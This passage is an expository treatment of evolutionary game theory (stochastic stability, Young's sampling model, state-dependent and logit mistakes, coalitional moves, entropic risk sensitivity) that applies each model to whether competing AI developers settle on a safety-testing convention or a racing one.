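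The long-run convention changes at a risk of about 0.81, although safety becomes risk-dominant at 0.78. The gap comes from the small number of players. A careful developer cannot meet itself, so it meets one fewer careful rival than a racer does. This also explains why a single lapse is enough to end the safety convention at a risk of 0.70. The lone racer meets nine careful rivals and earns 0.9, while each careful developer meets eight careful rivals and one racer and earns 0.889. Racing earns slightly more, so it spreads. A careful developer that chose its best reply would stay careful, because switching to racing would earn it only 0.85. A single lapse is therefore enough when developers copy whoever earns more, but not when they choose best replies.

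### Learning from a partial record

Young's players know less than the students do. In each period, one player is drawn at random from each of several groups, such as buyers and sellers, and a group may have only one member. Each player samples *k* of the last *m* plays, assumes that the present opponent will act as others did in that sample, and plays the best reply. Players don't need to know their opponents' payoffs or reasoning. According to Blume, Kandori, Mailath and Rob's players base their expectations on everyone's current play, while the expectations of Young's players depend on which plays they happen to sample. A developer in Young's model might hear how its rival handled ten of its last thirty releases, and decide on that basis whether to test its own next model.

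The state of the group is now the record of the last *m* plays. A convention is a record in which all *m* plays are the same strict equilibrium, meaning that any player who deviated alone would do worse. Every sample from such a record shows the same equilibrium, so without mistakes the players keep playing it.

Play can reach a convention because players sample the record at random. Consider two hunters with the payoffs from the stag hunt, each of whom samples two of the last six plays. The critical share is two thirds, so a hunter chooses stag only if the other hunted stag in both sampled plays. Suppose that in the last two periods the first hunter hunted stag and the second hunted hare. If both sample those two periods, both switch, and they miss each other again. But the second hunter may instead sample an earlier period in which the first hunted hare, and stay with hare. Then both hunt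 hare. If both hunt hare again in the next period, each may keep sampling periods in which both hunted hare, until hare fills the whole record. This sequence has a positive probability, and the hunters get endless chances at it, so it eventually happens.

Bokrantz (2010) summarises Young's proof in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*. There is a fixed number of periods *M* and a fixed probability *p* above zero such that, from any record, play reaches a convention within *M* periods with probability at least *p*. The probability that play has reached a convention after *rM* periods is therefore at least 1 − (1 − *p*)^*r*, which approaches 1 as *r* grows.

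The proof requires samples that leave out enough of the record. Young illustrates what can go wrong with a game in which two players each choose whether to yield. If only one yields, that player earns 1 and the other earns √2. If they make the same choice, both earn nothing. Players who see the entire record and have always made the same choice as each other will calculate the same best reply every time and keep earning nothing. The irrational payoff rules out ties, which might otherwise let them choose differently by chance. With partial samples, they eventually see different parts of the record and can choose differently. Later papers commonly assume that players sample at most half the record, although in coordination games with two actions any sample smaller than the whole record is enough.

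The game must also be weakly acyclic, Young's term for a game in which, from any combination of actions, some sequence of best replies by one player at a time leads to a strict equilibrium. Coordination games meet this condition. Blume gives an example of a game that fails it because, in one part of the game, one side does best by matching the other and the other does best by not being matched. Players in that part cycle through four combinations of actions and never reach the strict equilibrium elsewhere in the game.

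Which convention emerges without mistakes depends on luck with the samples as well as on the starting record.

### From mistakes to trees

Young then lets each player, with a small probability, ignore the sample and choose at random. With these mistakes, any record can eventually follow from any other, so the process has a single stationary distribution. The resistance of a move from one convention to another is the smallest number of mistakes needed for that move.

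In the stag hunt with samples of ten, a hunter switches from stag to hare once fewer than two thirds of the sampled plays are stag, which takes four hare plays. Switching from hare to stag takes seven stag plays. In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, enough different players have to make mistakes at about the same time to overturn a convention. In Young's model, one player can make all the mistakes in different periods, as long as the mistakes all remain within the last *m* plays. The other player may then happen to sample all of them, switch, and fill the record with the new behaviour, to which the first player responds in turn.

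With two conventions there is one route in each direction:

| Convention reached | Route | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | stag → hare | 4 |
| Stag | hare → stag | 7 |

Reaching Hare takes fewer mistakes, so the group plays it nearly all the time as mistakes become rare. With three or more conventions, comparing pairs is not enough, because the group can also move between two conventions through a third. Young's method considers, for each convention, every possible tree that leads to it. In each tree, exactly one arrow leaves every other convention, and following the arrows from anywhere leads to the chosen convention, the root. The resistance of a tree is the sum of the resistances of its arrows. The stochastically stable conventions are the roots of the trees with the least resistance.

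The method uses trees because, in a Markov process where every state can eventually lead to every other, a state's long-run share is proportional to a sum over all the trees rooted there. Each tree contributes the product of the probabilities along its arrows. In the simplest case, the ball in two valleys, the only tree rooted at the shallow valley is the arrow from the deep one, with probability 1/100, and the only tree rooted at the deep valley is the arrow from the shallow one, with probability 1/10. The shares are therefore 1/11 and 10/11. When mistakes are rare, a move with resistance *r* has a probability of roughly ε^*r*, so multiplying along a tree adds up the resistances. As ε shrinks, the tree with the smallest total outweighs all the others. Young proved that it is enough to draw these trees between conventions, which makes the calculation manageable even though the number of possible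 records is enormous.

### Two developers with different risks

In games with two players and two actions, the stochastically stable convention under Young's method is the risk-dominant one if the sample is large enough. With a sample of one, a single mistake overturns either convention, so neither has an advantage. *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning* (2012) requires the sample and the memory to both be sufficiently large, with the sample at most half the memory.

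Unlike the theorem of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, this result also covers players with different payoffs, such as developers that disagree about the danger. The risk-dominant equilibrium is then the one with the larger product of deviation losses, the amounts that each player would lose if it alone left the equilibrium. Suppose one developer puts its setback risk at 0.85, its rival puts its own at 0.75, and both act on their estimates. They would expect to lose 0.55 and 0.25 by leaving mutual safety, and 0.225 and 0.375 by leaving mutual racing. The products are 0.138 for safety and 0.084 for racing, so safety is risk-dominant, even though two developers that both estimated 0.75 would end up racing.

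Mutual safety breaks down most easily through the less worried developer, which starts to race once it sees racing in 40 per cent of the plays it samples. Mutual racing breaks down most easily through the more worried developer, which becomes careful once it sees caution in 29 per cent. Mutual safety therefore has the higher resistance and is the long-run convention, because the more worried developer's readiness to become careful outweighs its rival's readiness to race. If the rival's estimate falls below about 0.72, however, racing becomes the long-run convention again. At 0.70, the rival starts to race after seeing racing in just 18 per cent of its sample.

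### Three ways to own property

Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, considers three possible conventions for who owns a married couple's property: the wife, the husband, or both jointly. If prospective partners propose different arrangements, both get nothing. Sole ownership is worth 5 to the owner and 1 to the other partner, and joint ownership is worth 3 to each.

Resistance here is the share of one sex that must propose something new before the other sex wants to follow. Suppose wives own everything. A man gets 1 from accepting this and would get 3 from joint ownership, so he proposes joint ownership once more than a quarter of women do, since 3 × 1/4 = 1 × 3/4. The resistances are:

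- from either kind of sole ownership to joint ownership, 1/4
- from one kind of sole ownership to the other, 1/6
- from joint ownership to either kind of sole ownership, 3/8

Three trees lead to each arrangement, which makes nine in all. Their total resistances, in twenty-fourths so that they are easy to compare, are:

| Root | Both other arrangements lead straight to the root | One leads through joint ownership | One leads through the other kind of sole ownership |
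|---|---|---|---|
| Joint ownership | 12 | – | 10 (two such trees) |
| Wife owns | 13 | 15 | 13 |
| Husband owns | 13 | 15 | 13 |

The lowest total is 1/6 + 1/4 = 10/24, which two trees rooted at joint ownership share. In one, wives' ownership is replaced by husbands' ownership, which is then replaced by joint ownership. The other follows the same steps with the sexes reversed. Joint ownership is therefore stochastically stable. Young explains that extreme arrangements leave one side so dissatisfied that a few people trying something else are enough to win that side over. A balanced arrangement gives neither side as much reason to switch.

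He proves a general version for pure coordination games, in which players who fail to agree get nothing. The convention that prevails is efficient, meaning that no other would be better for everyone, and it comes close to maximizing the worst-off group's payoff, with each group's payoff measured as a fraction of the best it could get. For AI developers, this result bears on which standard they would share once they all wanted one. A testing standard that suited large laboratories and nearly ruined small ones would be easier to dislodge than one that both could live with. The result does not show whether developers would adopt any standard, because a developer that races while its rivals are careful still gets something.

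### When the risk-dominant convention loses

With three actions, the long-run convention need not be the risk-dominant one. Young's example in *The Evolution of Conventions* is a symmetric game, whose actions are here called Low, Middle and High after what they pay when both players choose them:

| Own choice | The other plays Low | The other plays Middle | The other plays High |
|---|---|---|---|
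| Low | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| High | 0 | 5 | 8 |

High gives the highest payoff when everyone chooses it, and it risk-dominates each of the other actions. For example, a player loses 3 by switching alone from High to Middle, but only 2 by switching alone from Middle to High. If High and Middle were the only actions, High would be the long-run convention.

Yet Middle is the stochastically stable convention. The easiest way to overturn High is for three eighths of the sample to be Low by mistake. High then earns 8 × 5/8 = 5, and Middle earns 5 whether it meets Low or High, so the players can switch to Middle. If the mistakes were plays of Middle instead, they would have to fill three fifths of the sample. Moving from Middle to High takes two fifths, and moving from Low to Middle takes one eighth. The best tree for Middle therefore totals 1/8 + 3/8 = 0.5, and the best tree for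 High, which runs from Low through Middle, totals 1/8 + 2/5 = 0.525. In a sample of forty plays, moving from High to Middle takes fifteen mistakes, and moving from Middle to High takes sixteen.

High is good when others play High and tolerable when they play Middle, but disastrous against Low. Middle does reasonably well against anything. Low therefore determines whether High or Middle is selected, even though nobody would choose Low in the long run. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* (Miȩkisz, 2007) includes a three-strategy game with the same property.

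The payoffs do not describe an AI race, since Low earns nothing against the other actions, whereas a racing developer does well against careful ones. Still, the example gives a reason not to treat the choice as one between full caution and none. Real developers can test only some models, or test for only some dangers. Whether strict precautions would survive in the long run may depend on how they fare against practices that nobody expects to prevail, and a two-action model leaves those practices out.

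A stronger condition restores the simple result. Call an action ½-dominant if it is a best reply whenever at least half of the others choose it, whatever the rest do. High is not ½-dominant, because if half the others play High and half play Low, High earns 4 and Middle earns 5. It would be if the payoff from mutual High were 10 instead of 8. Ellison's *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (2000) extends the two-action result to ½-dominant equilibria in games of any size. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) credits Toshimasa Maruta with a closely related result for symmetric two-player games. It shows that an equilibrium that is risk-dominant in this stronger sense, called globally risk-dominant, is stochastically stable whenever one exists.

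### What "selected" means

Both 1993 papers start from players who adapt without much foresight, add rare mistakes, and ask which convention takes the most mistakes to leave and the fewest to reach. With two actions and symmetric payoffs they agree on risk dominance once the relevant number is large. For Kandori, Mailath and Rob that number is how many players there are, and for Young it is how many past plays each player samples. The difference matters for an industry with few firms but many releases to remember. These are the counts for the short race, with ten developers in one model and samples of ten plays in the other:

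| Setback risk | Model | Mistakes that end racing | Mistakes that end safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Ten developers | 10 | 1 |
| 0.70 | Samples of ten plays | 9 | 2 |
| 0.85 | Ten developers | 4 | 7 |
| 0.85 | Samples of ten plays | 3 | 8 |

Young's mistake counts favour safety slightly more because his players compare what each action would earn against the same sample, so a careful developer isn't disadvantaged by being unable to meet itself. The counts also hold even when there are only two developers, as long as each remembers enough of what the other did.

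The result also depends on how players sample their memory. Bokrantz describes a 1995 variant by the economist Sjaak Hurkens in which players may draw the same past play more than once. One mistake can then fill a whole sample and overturn either convention, so both keep a positive share of the time and risk dominance no longer determines which one is selected. AI developers could plausibly double-count in this way, since a company that reads ten articles about a rival skipping its tests may react as if it had seen ten lapses.

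In either model, the selected convention need not be the better one. At a setback risk of 0.70, developers spend nearly all their time earning 0.45 each when they could earn 1. Selection can also be weak at realistic mistake rates. At a setback risk of 0.80, it takes six mistakes to end racing and five to end safety, so racing is the selected convention. But racing takes up all of the time only in the limit as the mistake rate approaches zero. If each of the ten developers errs in 30 per cent of periods, safety still takes up 24 per cent of the time, falling to 8 per cent at a mistake rate of 10 per cent and 0.8 per cent at 1 per cent.

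The result holds even if one developer errs ten times as often as another, because a fixed factor does not change the power of ε. But counting mistakes does assume that they do not become disproportionately rarer when they lead to larger losses. At a setback risk of 0.85, a developer that lapses from mutual safety loses 0.55 and one that lapses from mutual racing loses 0.225, yet each lapse counts as one mistake. More recent work often drops this assumption. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026), for instance, still finds the stochastically stable convention by comparing how hard each one is to leave, but measures the difficulty as an escape cost instead of a number of mistakes.

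## What counts as a mistake and why it decides the result

Counting mistakes is a fair way to compare two conventions only if mistakes are about equally likely under both, which is doubtful for AI developers. A company that runs safety tests can easily skip one, but a company that has never run any must hire people and build tools before it can deviate by running one. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, showed that such differences in the likelihood of mistakes can lead to the long-run selection of any outcome that is stable without mistakes.

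### Rarer mistakes in one convention

Their example is a stag hunt with larger numbers:

| Own choice | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 8 | 0 |
| Hare | 4 | 6 |

The critical share for stag is three fifths, so hare is risk-dominant even though mutual stag gives a higher payoff. In a large group, two fifths of the players must err to end the stag convention, and three fifths must err to end the hare convention. If everyone errs at the same rate ε, hare prevails.

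Bergin and Lipman then let players err at a different rate, ε^α, whenever the group is in stag's basin of attraction. Their reason is that stag hunters already earn the highest payoff in the game and have little cause to experiment, while hare hunters may experiment in the hope of something better. In a group of *N* players, the chance of ending the stag convention is now of the order ε^(0.4α*N*), against ε^(0.6*N*) for hare. Stag is harder to end when 0.4α exceeds 0.6, so the long-run result flips from hare to stag when α passes 3/2. In a group of ten, four mistakes end stag and seven end hare, so α has to pass 7/4.

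If mistakes among stag hunters were rarer only by a fixed multiple, hare would remain the long-run outcome. An exponent has a stronger effect because the gap widens as ε falls. With α = 3/2, mistakes among stag hunters are ten times rarer than among hare hunters when ε is 1 per cent, and a hundred times rarer when ε is 0.01 per cent.

Their general theorem covers any adjustment process with finitely many states and almost any assumption about what happens when someone makes a mistake, as long as mistakes can eventually lead from every state to every other. If mistake rates can differ between states, every long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes is also the limit of some process in which mistakes become vanishingly rare. Without mistakes, the hunters may end up all hunting stag or all hunting hare. Suitable mistake rates can therefore lead them to either convention, or to spend,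 for example, 70 per cent of the time in one and 30 per cent in the other.

The theorems of 1993 remain true, but their sharp prediction depends on the assumption that all mistake rates go to zero at the same speed. Bergin and Lipman see no way to defend or reject that assumption without a theory of why mistakes happen. If mistakes are experiments, they should be rarer where payoffs are high. If they are errors of calculation, they should be more common in complicated situations. If they are pure noise, the rates should be equal. Bergin and Lipman also point to a result of Blume's in which players are less likely to make mistakes in a state the more often they have visited it. A group can then stay permanently in the states it happens to visit early, so that its history rather than the payoffs determines the long-run outcome. Something similar may happen with a testing practice that a company's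 staff have followed for years and no longer think to question.

### Mistakes that become rarer as they cost more

The most popular theory of mistakes is logit choice, which Blume brought into economics in 1993. A player chooses each action with a probability proportional to *e*^(π/η), where π is the action's payoff and η is the noise level. In *Positive feedback in coordination games*, Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018) compare logit with uniform mistakes by the cost of an error, meaning how fast its probability vanishes as the noise does. This cost is always 1 for a uniform mistake, while for a logit mistake it is the payoff the player loses by making it.

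In the short race at a setback risk of 0.85, a developer that lapses loses 0.55 under mutual safety and 0.225 under mutual racing. Under logit choice with a noise level of 0.1, a careful developer therefore lapses 0.4 per cent of the time and a racer 9.5 per cent of the time. Each lapse also reduces the loss from the next one, which shrinks to zero as the group approaches the critical share.

The risk-dominant convention is still selected under logit mistakes, and in a symmetric game with two actions its advantage grows. The total loss from ending a convention is the sum of the losses from each mistake along the way. In a large group this sum is the area of a triangle, half the initial loss times the share of players who must err. Both factors are proportional to the loss from deviating alone, so the ratio of the two conventions' losses is squared. At a setback risk of 0.85, ending safety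 takes 2.4 times as many mistakes as ending racing when mistakes are uniform, and 6 times the total loss under logit. At 0.70 racing has the advantage, and squaring raises it from 4.5 to about 20.

In *Building Stable Conventions*, Newton (2018) proves a more general result for two actions. Suppose one action is risk-dominant for every player, and each player's chance of switching depends only on its own payoff loss and never rises with that loss. Then the convention of playing that action is stochastically stable, even if every player follows a different rule of this kind. Among ten developers, some could lapse by oversight and others after weighing the loss, and the risk-dominant convention would still be stochastically stable.

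The result changes if players also care about one another's payoffs. Newton's condition is then a weighted average of ordinary risk dominance and a second comparison, based on whether a player's choice of the action benefits the other player. In the race, the second comparison always favours safety, because a developer is better off with a careful rival than a racing one. At a setback risk of 0.70, safety becomes risk-dominant once developers give their rival's payoff a weight of 19 per cent and their own 81 per cent.

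Errors might also depend on how hard players try to avoid them. In a 2002 paper that Newton's earlier work summarises, Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull let players make an effort to control their mistakes, and players try harder where a mistake would hurt them more. Under their conditions, the error rates in different states still shrink at comparable speeds, so they differ by roughly a fixed multiple. This difference doesn't change which convention is selected, and the risk-dominant one prevails as in Young's model.

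Ille, in *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*, doubts that error rates shrink to zero. A player who loses almost nothing by erring has little reason to stop, and near the critical share every player is in that position. Ille finds that if the two basins are about equally large, the group may stay near a mixture of the two conventions and never settle on either. Under logit choice, this could happen to developers. At a setback risk of 0.78, where neither convention has much of an advantage, a large group has only one resting point once the noise is high enough for a developer among careful rivals to lapse about 12 per cent of the time. At that resting point, roughly half the developers are careful and half race.

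### An action that nobody should take

With a third action, the result depends heavily on which mistakes players make. In the previous section's game of Low, Middle and High, uniform mistakes selected Middle because a run of Low plays was the easiest way to move the group away from High. But logit choice makes a mistake less likely the more the player loses by it, and a player who chooses Low among High players loses 8. In a large group, that route has a resistance of about 2.0, while the direct route from High to Middle has a resistance of 0.9. Logit choice selects High because the move back from Middle to High has a resistance of only 0.4.

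The third action can have this influence even when it is strictly dominated, that is, worse than some other action whatever the opponent does. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (Newton, 2008) describes a two-player game with two equilibria, one giving the first player 6 and the second player 2, the other giving them 2 and 6. The second player also has a dominated action that would give the first player 30. If the second player chooses it by mistake in just over a sixteenth of the sampled plays, the first player abandons the second equilibrium to try for the 30. Upsetting the first equilibrium takes mistakes in a quarter of the sample. Uniform mistakes thus select the first equilibrium because of an action that the second player has no reason to take.

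Adding an action that is never worth choosing can also change which convention is selected in the AI race. Suppose developers could attack their rivals' systems. An attack earns the attacker −1, so racing is always better. It leaves a racing victim with 0.45 but a careful one with −2, because careful developers publish more about their systems. At a setback risk of 0.85, safety now collapses when 18 per cent of a large group attack by mistake, while racing still collapses only when 29 per cent are careful by mistake. Racing is therefore selected under uniform mistakes, although safety remains risk-dominant when racing is the only alternative. Logit choice restores safety because it makes mistakes less likely the more payoff they lose, and a developer that attacks among careful rivals gives up 2.

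### Deliberate deviations

Activists who refuse to follow a custom accept a loss now because they would prefer a new custom if others joined them, so their refusal is not an error in the ordinary sense. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) build deviations of this kind into the theory in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*. They object that in the standard model, the people who benefit from an unequal custom are the ones who bring it down, by making mistakes against their own interest.

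Young's marriage example shows the difference if the spouses are replaced by a landlord and a tenant, who earn 5 and 1 under an unequal contract and 3 each under an equal one. With uniform mistakes, a quarter of the landlords can end the unequal contract, while ending the equal one takes three eighths of the tenants, so the equal contract, which is also risk-dominant, prevails. If people deviate only towards the contract they prefer, the unequal contract ends when five eighths of the tenants refuse it, and the equal one ends when three quarters of the landlords do. The equal contract still prevails if there are as many tenants as landlords. But if there are more than six tenants for every five landlords, the unequal contract prevails, because five eighths of the tenants are then more people than three quarters of the landlords, and they must all happen to refuse at about the same time.

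Hwang and colleagues prove the general result that a convention can be stochastically stable even if it is unequal, inefficient and risk-dominated, provided that deviations are deliberate enough and the poorer group is large enough. This changes the earlier conclusion about testing standards. A standard that suits two large laboratories and burdens eight small ones might be quite durable, because two firms are far more likely than five or six to happen to change together.

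When all developers agree that mutual safety is better, deliberate deviations favor safety instead. Nobody deliberately breaks a convention that everyone prefers, so only accidental lapses can end safety, while racing developers sometimes try caution on purpose. With ten developers at a setback risk of 0.76, it takes seven careful moves to end racing and four lapses to end safety, so safety prevails once lapses occur at a rate below ε^(7/4), where ε is the rate of deliberate caution. At 0.70, if developers choose best replies, it takes nine careful moves to end racing and two lapses to end safety, so the lapse rate must be below ε^4.5. Deliberate caution can therefore overcome a modest disadvantage but hardly a large one. A developer that expects to win the race outright may also prefer racing, in which case its deliberate deviations favor racing.

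Players can seek a better outcome without knowing which outcome that is. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) analyses a learning process in which each player holds beliefs about the others, tests them against what it observes, and replaces them at random if they fail. A player sometimes replaces beliefs that pass, but less often the better it is doing. In the long run, the players settle near the equilibria that give the worst-off player the most, measured on a scale that the designer of the learning rule can choose. Risk dominance doesn't affect which equilibria are selected, because the player doing worst is the most likely to unsettle the group. Under this process, mutual safety would prevail in the short race wherever it is an equilibrium.

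In Wang and Wu's own application, firms that learn this way while competing over how much to produce end up colluding, and every firm earns more than it would under ordinary competition. The rule selects outcomes that are good for the firms because they are the players in the game, and it does not take customers into account.

### Moving together

In the standard model, a joint change by two players is as unlikely as two independent mistakes, even if it benefits both. Newton (2008) considers this unrealistic, because people sometimes meet and agree on what to do. In Newton's model, profitable joint moves are more likely than unprofitable individual mistakes, and moves by smaller coalitions are more likely than moves by larger ones. In a game with two players and two actions, an equilibrium that is better for both is then always selected. Risk dominance decides the result only when the players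 disagree about which equilibrium is better.

Newton also asks how rare joint moves can be if the better equilibrium is still to prevail. In a symmetric game where a single mistake has probability ε and a joint move has probability ε^λ, it prevails if λ is no greater than the loss from abandoning it unilaterally, divided by the loss from abandoning the other equilibrium unilaterally. For two developers at a setback risk of 0.76, this ratio is 0.28/0.36, or 0.78. If each developer lapses in 1 per cent of periods, they would have to move to caution together in at least 2.8 per cent. At a setback risk of 0.70, the ratio is 0.22 and the required share rises to 36 per cent, which is hard to believe of competitors.

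The requirement is so steep because each joint move adds only one careful play to the record, and the developers must repeat it until caution fills enough of the sample. Newton suggests that partners who have tried something that works would carry on with it, and that this would also greatly shorten the wait. Among ten developers, the number needed for a lasting pact depends on the setback risk. At a risk of 0.85, four careful developers earn 0.33 each instead of 0.225, and none would gain by going back to racing. At 0.70, six developers could raise their payoffs from 0.45 to 0.56, but any one of them would then earn 0.70 by racing while the other five stayed careful. At that risk, the pact holds by itself only with nine members.

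With more than two players, some can also form a pact against another. Newton describes a game in which three players earn 4 each, but two of them can raise their payoffs to 5 by moving together, which leaves the third with nothing. The third player's best reply then leads to an outcome in which each earns 3. This outcome prevails because the players can leave it only if all three move together, and pairs form more easily than trios. Two laboratories that agreed to share data and skip tests could similarly start a process that leaves every laboratory worse off, including themselves.

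### Attitudes to risk

All these models assume that players compare average payoffs. Two papers from 2026 replace the average with the entropic risk measure, (1/β) log E[*e*^(β*R*)], where *R* is the uncertain payoff and E stands for the average. A positive β gives extra weight to high payoffs and describes a player who likes risk. A negative β gives extra weight to low ones, and β = 0 is the ordinary average.

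According to *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, the critical share for the first action becomes

(*e*^(β*d*) − *e*^(β*b*)) / (*e*^(β*a*) − *e*^(β*c*) + *e*^(β*d*) − *e*^(β*b*)),

where *a* and *b* are the first action's payoffs against each action and *c* and *d* are the second's. In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2, the critical share for stag is 2/3 at β = 0, 0.88 at β = −0.5 and 0.02 at β = 2. It passes one half at β = 0.28, a mild taste for risk: such a hunter values an even chance of 4 or nothing at about 2.5 instead of 2. Beyond that point a large group hunts stag in the long run. The paper proves the pattern for uniform mistakes and for logit choice, although the turning point may differ between them. Risk dominance in the usual sense survives only if one action has both the better equilibrium and the better worst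 case, and then it wins at every β.

In the race, the measure captures the danger that a careful developer meets a racer and gets nothing. At a setback risk of 0.85, where average payoffs favour safety, a large group of developers would end up racing if β were below about −1.5. A developer with β at that level values an even chance of 1 or nothing at 0.33. So firms could race because they are cautious, if they fear being left behind. However, the payoffs already average over the developer's own chance of ruin, so a firm that feared ruin as much as it feared its rivals would find racing less attractive than the payoffs imply.

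Developers are unlikely to share one attitude to risk. In *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026) put 30 players with β = 2 and 70 with β = −0.5 into the same stag hunt. The 30 hunt stag as soon as three others out of a hundred do, while the 70 hunt stag only once about 88 do. A polarised state, in which the 30 hunt stag and the 70 hunt hare, therefore sustains itself. Reaching it takes 3 mistakes from the hare convention and 13 from the stag convention, while going back takes 28 and 58 respectively. The trees with the fewest mistakes total 16 for the polarised state, 41 for hare and 61 for stag, so the group spends nearly all its time divided. The average payoff is 1.97, below the 2 that everyone would get from hare and far below the 4 from stag. The 30 do worse, earning 1.2 on average while the others earn 2.3.

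Polarisation can prevail only if the critical shares of the two groups differ by more than one half and neither group is too small. Mohammadi and colleagues then ask what a planner could do by making some players bolder. If a hundred players all start with β = 0, raising 34 of them to β = 2 makes stag the long-run convention. Raising any share between about 4 per cent and a third produces polarisation instead, and leaves the players worse off on average than before. Making the chosen players even bolder does not help if there are too few of them. If these payoffs resemble the developers', persuading two or three firms in ten to be careful regardless of the consequences for themselves could leave those firms much worse off without changing how the others behave.

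### Measured mistakes

Laboratory experiments can show which of these theories describes people. Hwang and colleagues report two from 2016, both with coordination games. In Wooyoung Lim and Philip Neary's experiment, 2.25 per cent of subjects made a mistake when the best reply was the option they preferred, compared with 20.85 per cent when it was the option they liked less. In Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax's experiment, 96 per cent of decisions were best replies to current play. Deviations were rarer when they reduced the subject's payoff more, and also when the best reply was the preferred option.

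Both results are evidence against uniform mistakes. They support errors whose probability depends on the payoff lost, as in logit choice, and errors that tend in a particular direction, as in Hwang and colleagues' own model. The gap in Lim and Neary's data is large enough to change which outcome is selected in Bergin and Lipman's game. If ε is 20.85 per cent, then 2.25 per cent is about ε^2.4, well past the threshold exponent of 3/2.

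If developers lapsed at these rates, with racers trying caution in 20.85 per cent of periods and careful developers racing in 2.25 per cent, ten developers facing a setback risk of 0.76 would act carefully about 96 per cent of the time, even though uniform mistakes select racing at that risk. At 0.70 they would still race practically all the time, since two lapses end safety and nine of the ten would have to turn careful to restore it. However, laboratory subjects pay nothing to switch, whereas firms do, and switching to racing is usually cheaper for firms than switching to caution.

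### Developers' mistakes

Of all the lapses, a skipped evaluation best fits the uniform model's assumption that the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on the loss it causes. A manager with a release date a week away sees the time saved and probably not the long-run loss, so the size of that loss may have little effect on the decision. But a skipped evaluation is the worst fit for the assumption that mistakes are equally likely from safety and from racing. Only a company that runs evaluations can skip one, so deadlines produce lapses from safety and hardly any from racing.

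With ten developers at a setback risk of 0.85, four lapses into caution end racing and seven safety lapses end safety, so safety prevails when both are equally common. The table shows how common safety lapses must become before the group spends half its time racing:

| Chance that a racing developer tries caution in a period | Chance that a careful developer lapses, at which the two conventions tie | Ratio |
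|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 3 |
| 1% | 8% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 21 |

If racing developers hardly ever try caution, the required ratio is large, but safety lapses need not be frequent. If each racing developer would turn careful once in a thousand periods, the group loses its safety convention, on balance, when each careful developer skips its precautions about once in fifty periods. That does not seem a high rate for companies working to deadlines, so safety's theoretical advantage at 0.85 looks rather small.

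A change of leadership can push a company either way and happens to careful and racing developers alike, so it comes closest to the mistakes in the 1993 papers, which are equally likely under either convention. But it lasts longer than a skipped test. If a new chief executive reverses the company's policy in 1 per cent of quarters and each reversal lasts ten quarters, about one developer in ten is departing from the convention at any moment. The group then behaves more as if its mistake rate were 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and lapses that began in different years can overlap and add up.

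A developer's deliberate probes depend on what it hopes for. If it publishes its test results to see whether rivals will follow, it is deviating towards a convention it would prefer. If it quietly shortens its testing to see whether anyone reacts, it may only want the advantage of racing alone, but it can still start the change to a convention it would like less.

The models are weakest on events that hit all developers at once, such as a rumour that a rival country is about to pull ahead, or an accident that frightens the whole industry. Nearly all assume that players err independently, though Hwang and colleagues concede that real deviations are probably at least weakly correlated. With ten developers at 0.85 and independent mistakes in 1 per cent of periods, seven developers would lapse together about once in 860 billion periods. A common shock that made all ten race once in ten thousand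 periods would therefore cause practically every collapse of the safety convention. If another, equally frequent shock made all ten careful, the group would split its time about evenly between the two conventions, whatever the payoffs. If shocks towards racing were three times as frequent as shocks towards care, the group would race about three quarters of the time.

Payoffs regain some influence if a shock only confuses developers. If every developer then chooses as if by tossing a coin, the group returns to safety whenever at least four of the ten happen to be careful. That happens after 83 per cent of shocks, and the group races after the other 17 per cent. With independent mistakes at a rate of 1 per cent, it would race less than a millionth of the time.

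## The number of developers and how they copy each other

Most of the examples so far had ten developers, and the theorems behind them are simplest for very large groups. Only a handful of firms develop frontier AI, and a small group is more likely to end up racing. The size of this effect depends on whether developers copy the rivals that do best or work out their own best replies.

### Fewer developers, more racing

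Kandori, Mailath and Rob's theorem compares the critical level *z*\* with half the number of players. Written out in payoffs, it means that a group of *N* players follows A in the long run if

*a*(*N* − 2) + *bN* > *cN* + *d*(*N* − 2).

In a large group the 2s hardly matter, which leaves risk dominance, *a* + *b* > *c* + *d*. In a small group they reduce the weight of *a* and *d*, the payoffs from meeting someone who acts the same way, because a player never meets itself. Two careful developers earn much more together than two racers do, so safety loses more from this than racing does. In the short race with *s* = 1.5, safety meets the condition above these setback risks:

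| Developers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setback risk | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

With two developers no risk is high enough, since a racer always does better than the careful rival it is racing against.

With a setback risk of 0.85 and six developers, *z*\* is 2.7, so it takes three mistakes to end racing and four to end safety. With five developers, *z*\* is just under 2.5, which technically satisfies the condition, but it takes three mistakes to end either convention, so the counts tie. With four, it takes three mistakes to end racing and only two to end safety. If each developer errs in one period out of ten, six developers are careful about 93 per cent of the time, five about half the time and four about 7 per cent of the time. Two mergers could therefore turn a careful industry into a racing one without any change in the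 payoffs or the danger. Safety's advantage does not grow steadily with the number of developers, because mistakes come in whole numbers. With seven developers the counts tie again, at four mistakes each way.

Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, show that the same inequality decides which action is more common in many other models, however often players make mistakes and however strongly payoffs influence them. The result requires only that a player's payoffs add up across its encounters and that players respond to differences in payoff. Solving the inequality for *N* gives the group size at which the more common action changes, *N*\* = 2(*a* − *d*)/(*a* − *d* + *b* − *c*). In the short race at a setback risk of 0.80, safety is more common only if there are more than 14 developers. At 0.79 it takes 25, and at 0.77 no number is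 enough. If players could also meet themselves, the group-size correction would disappear and risk dominance alone would decide which action is more common.
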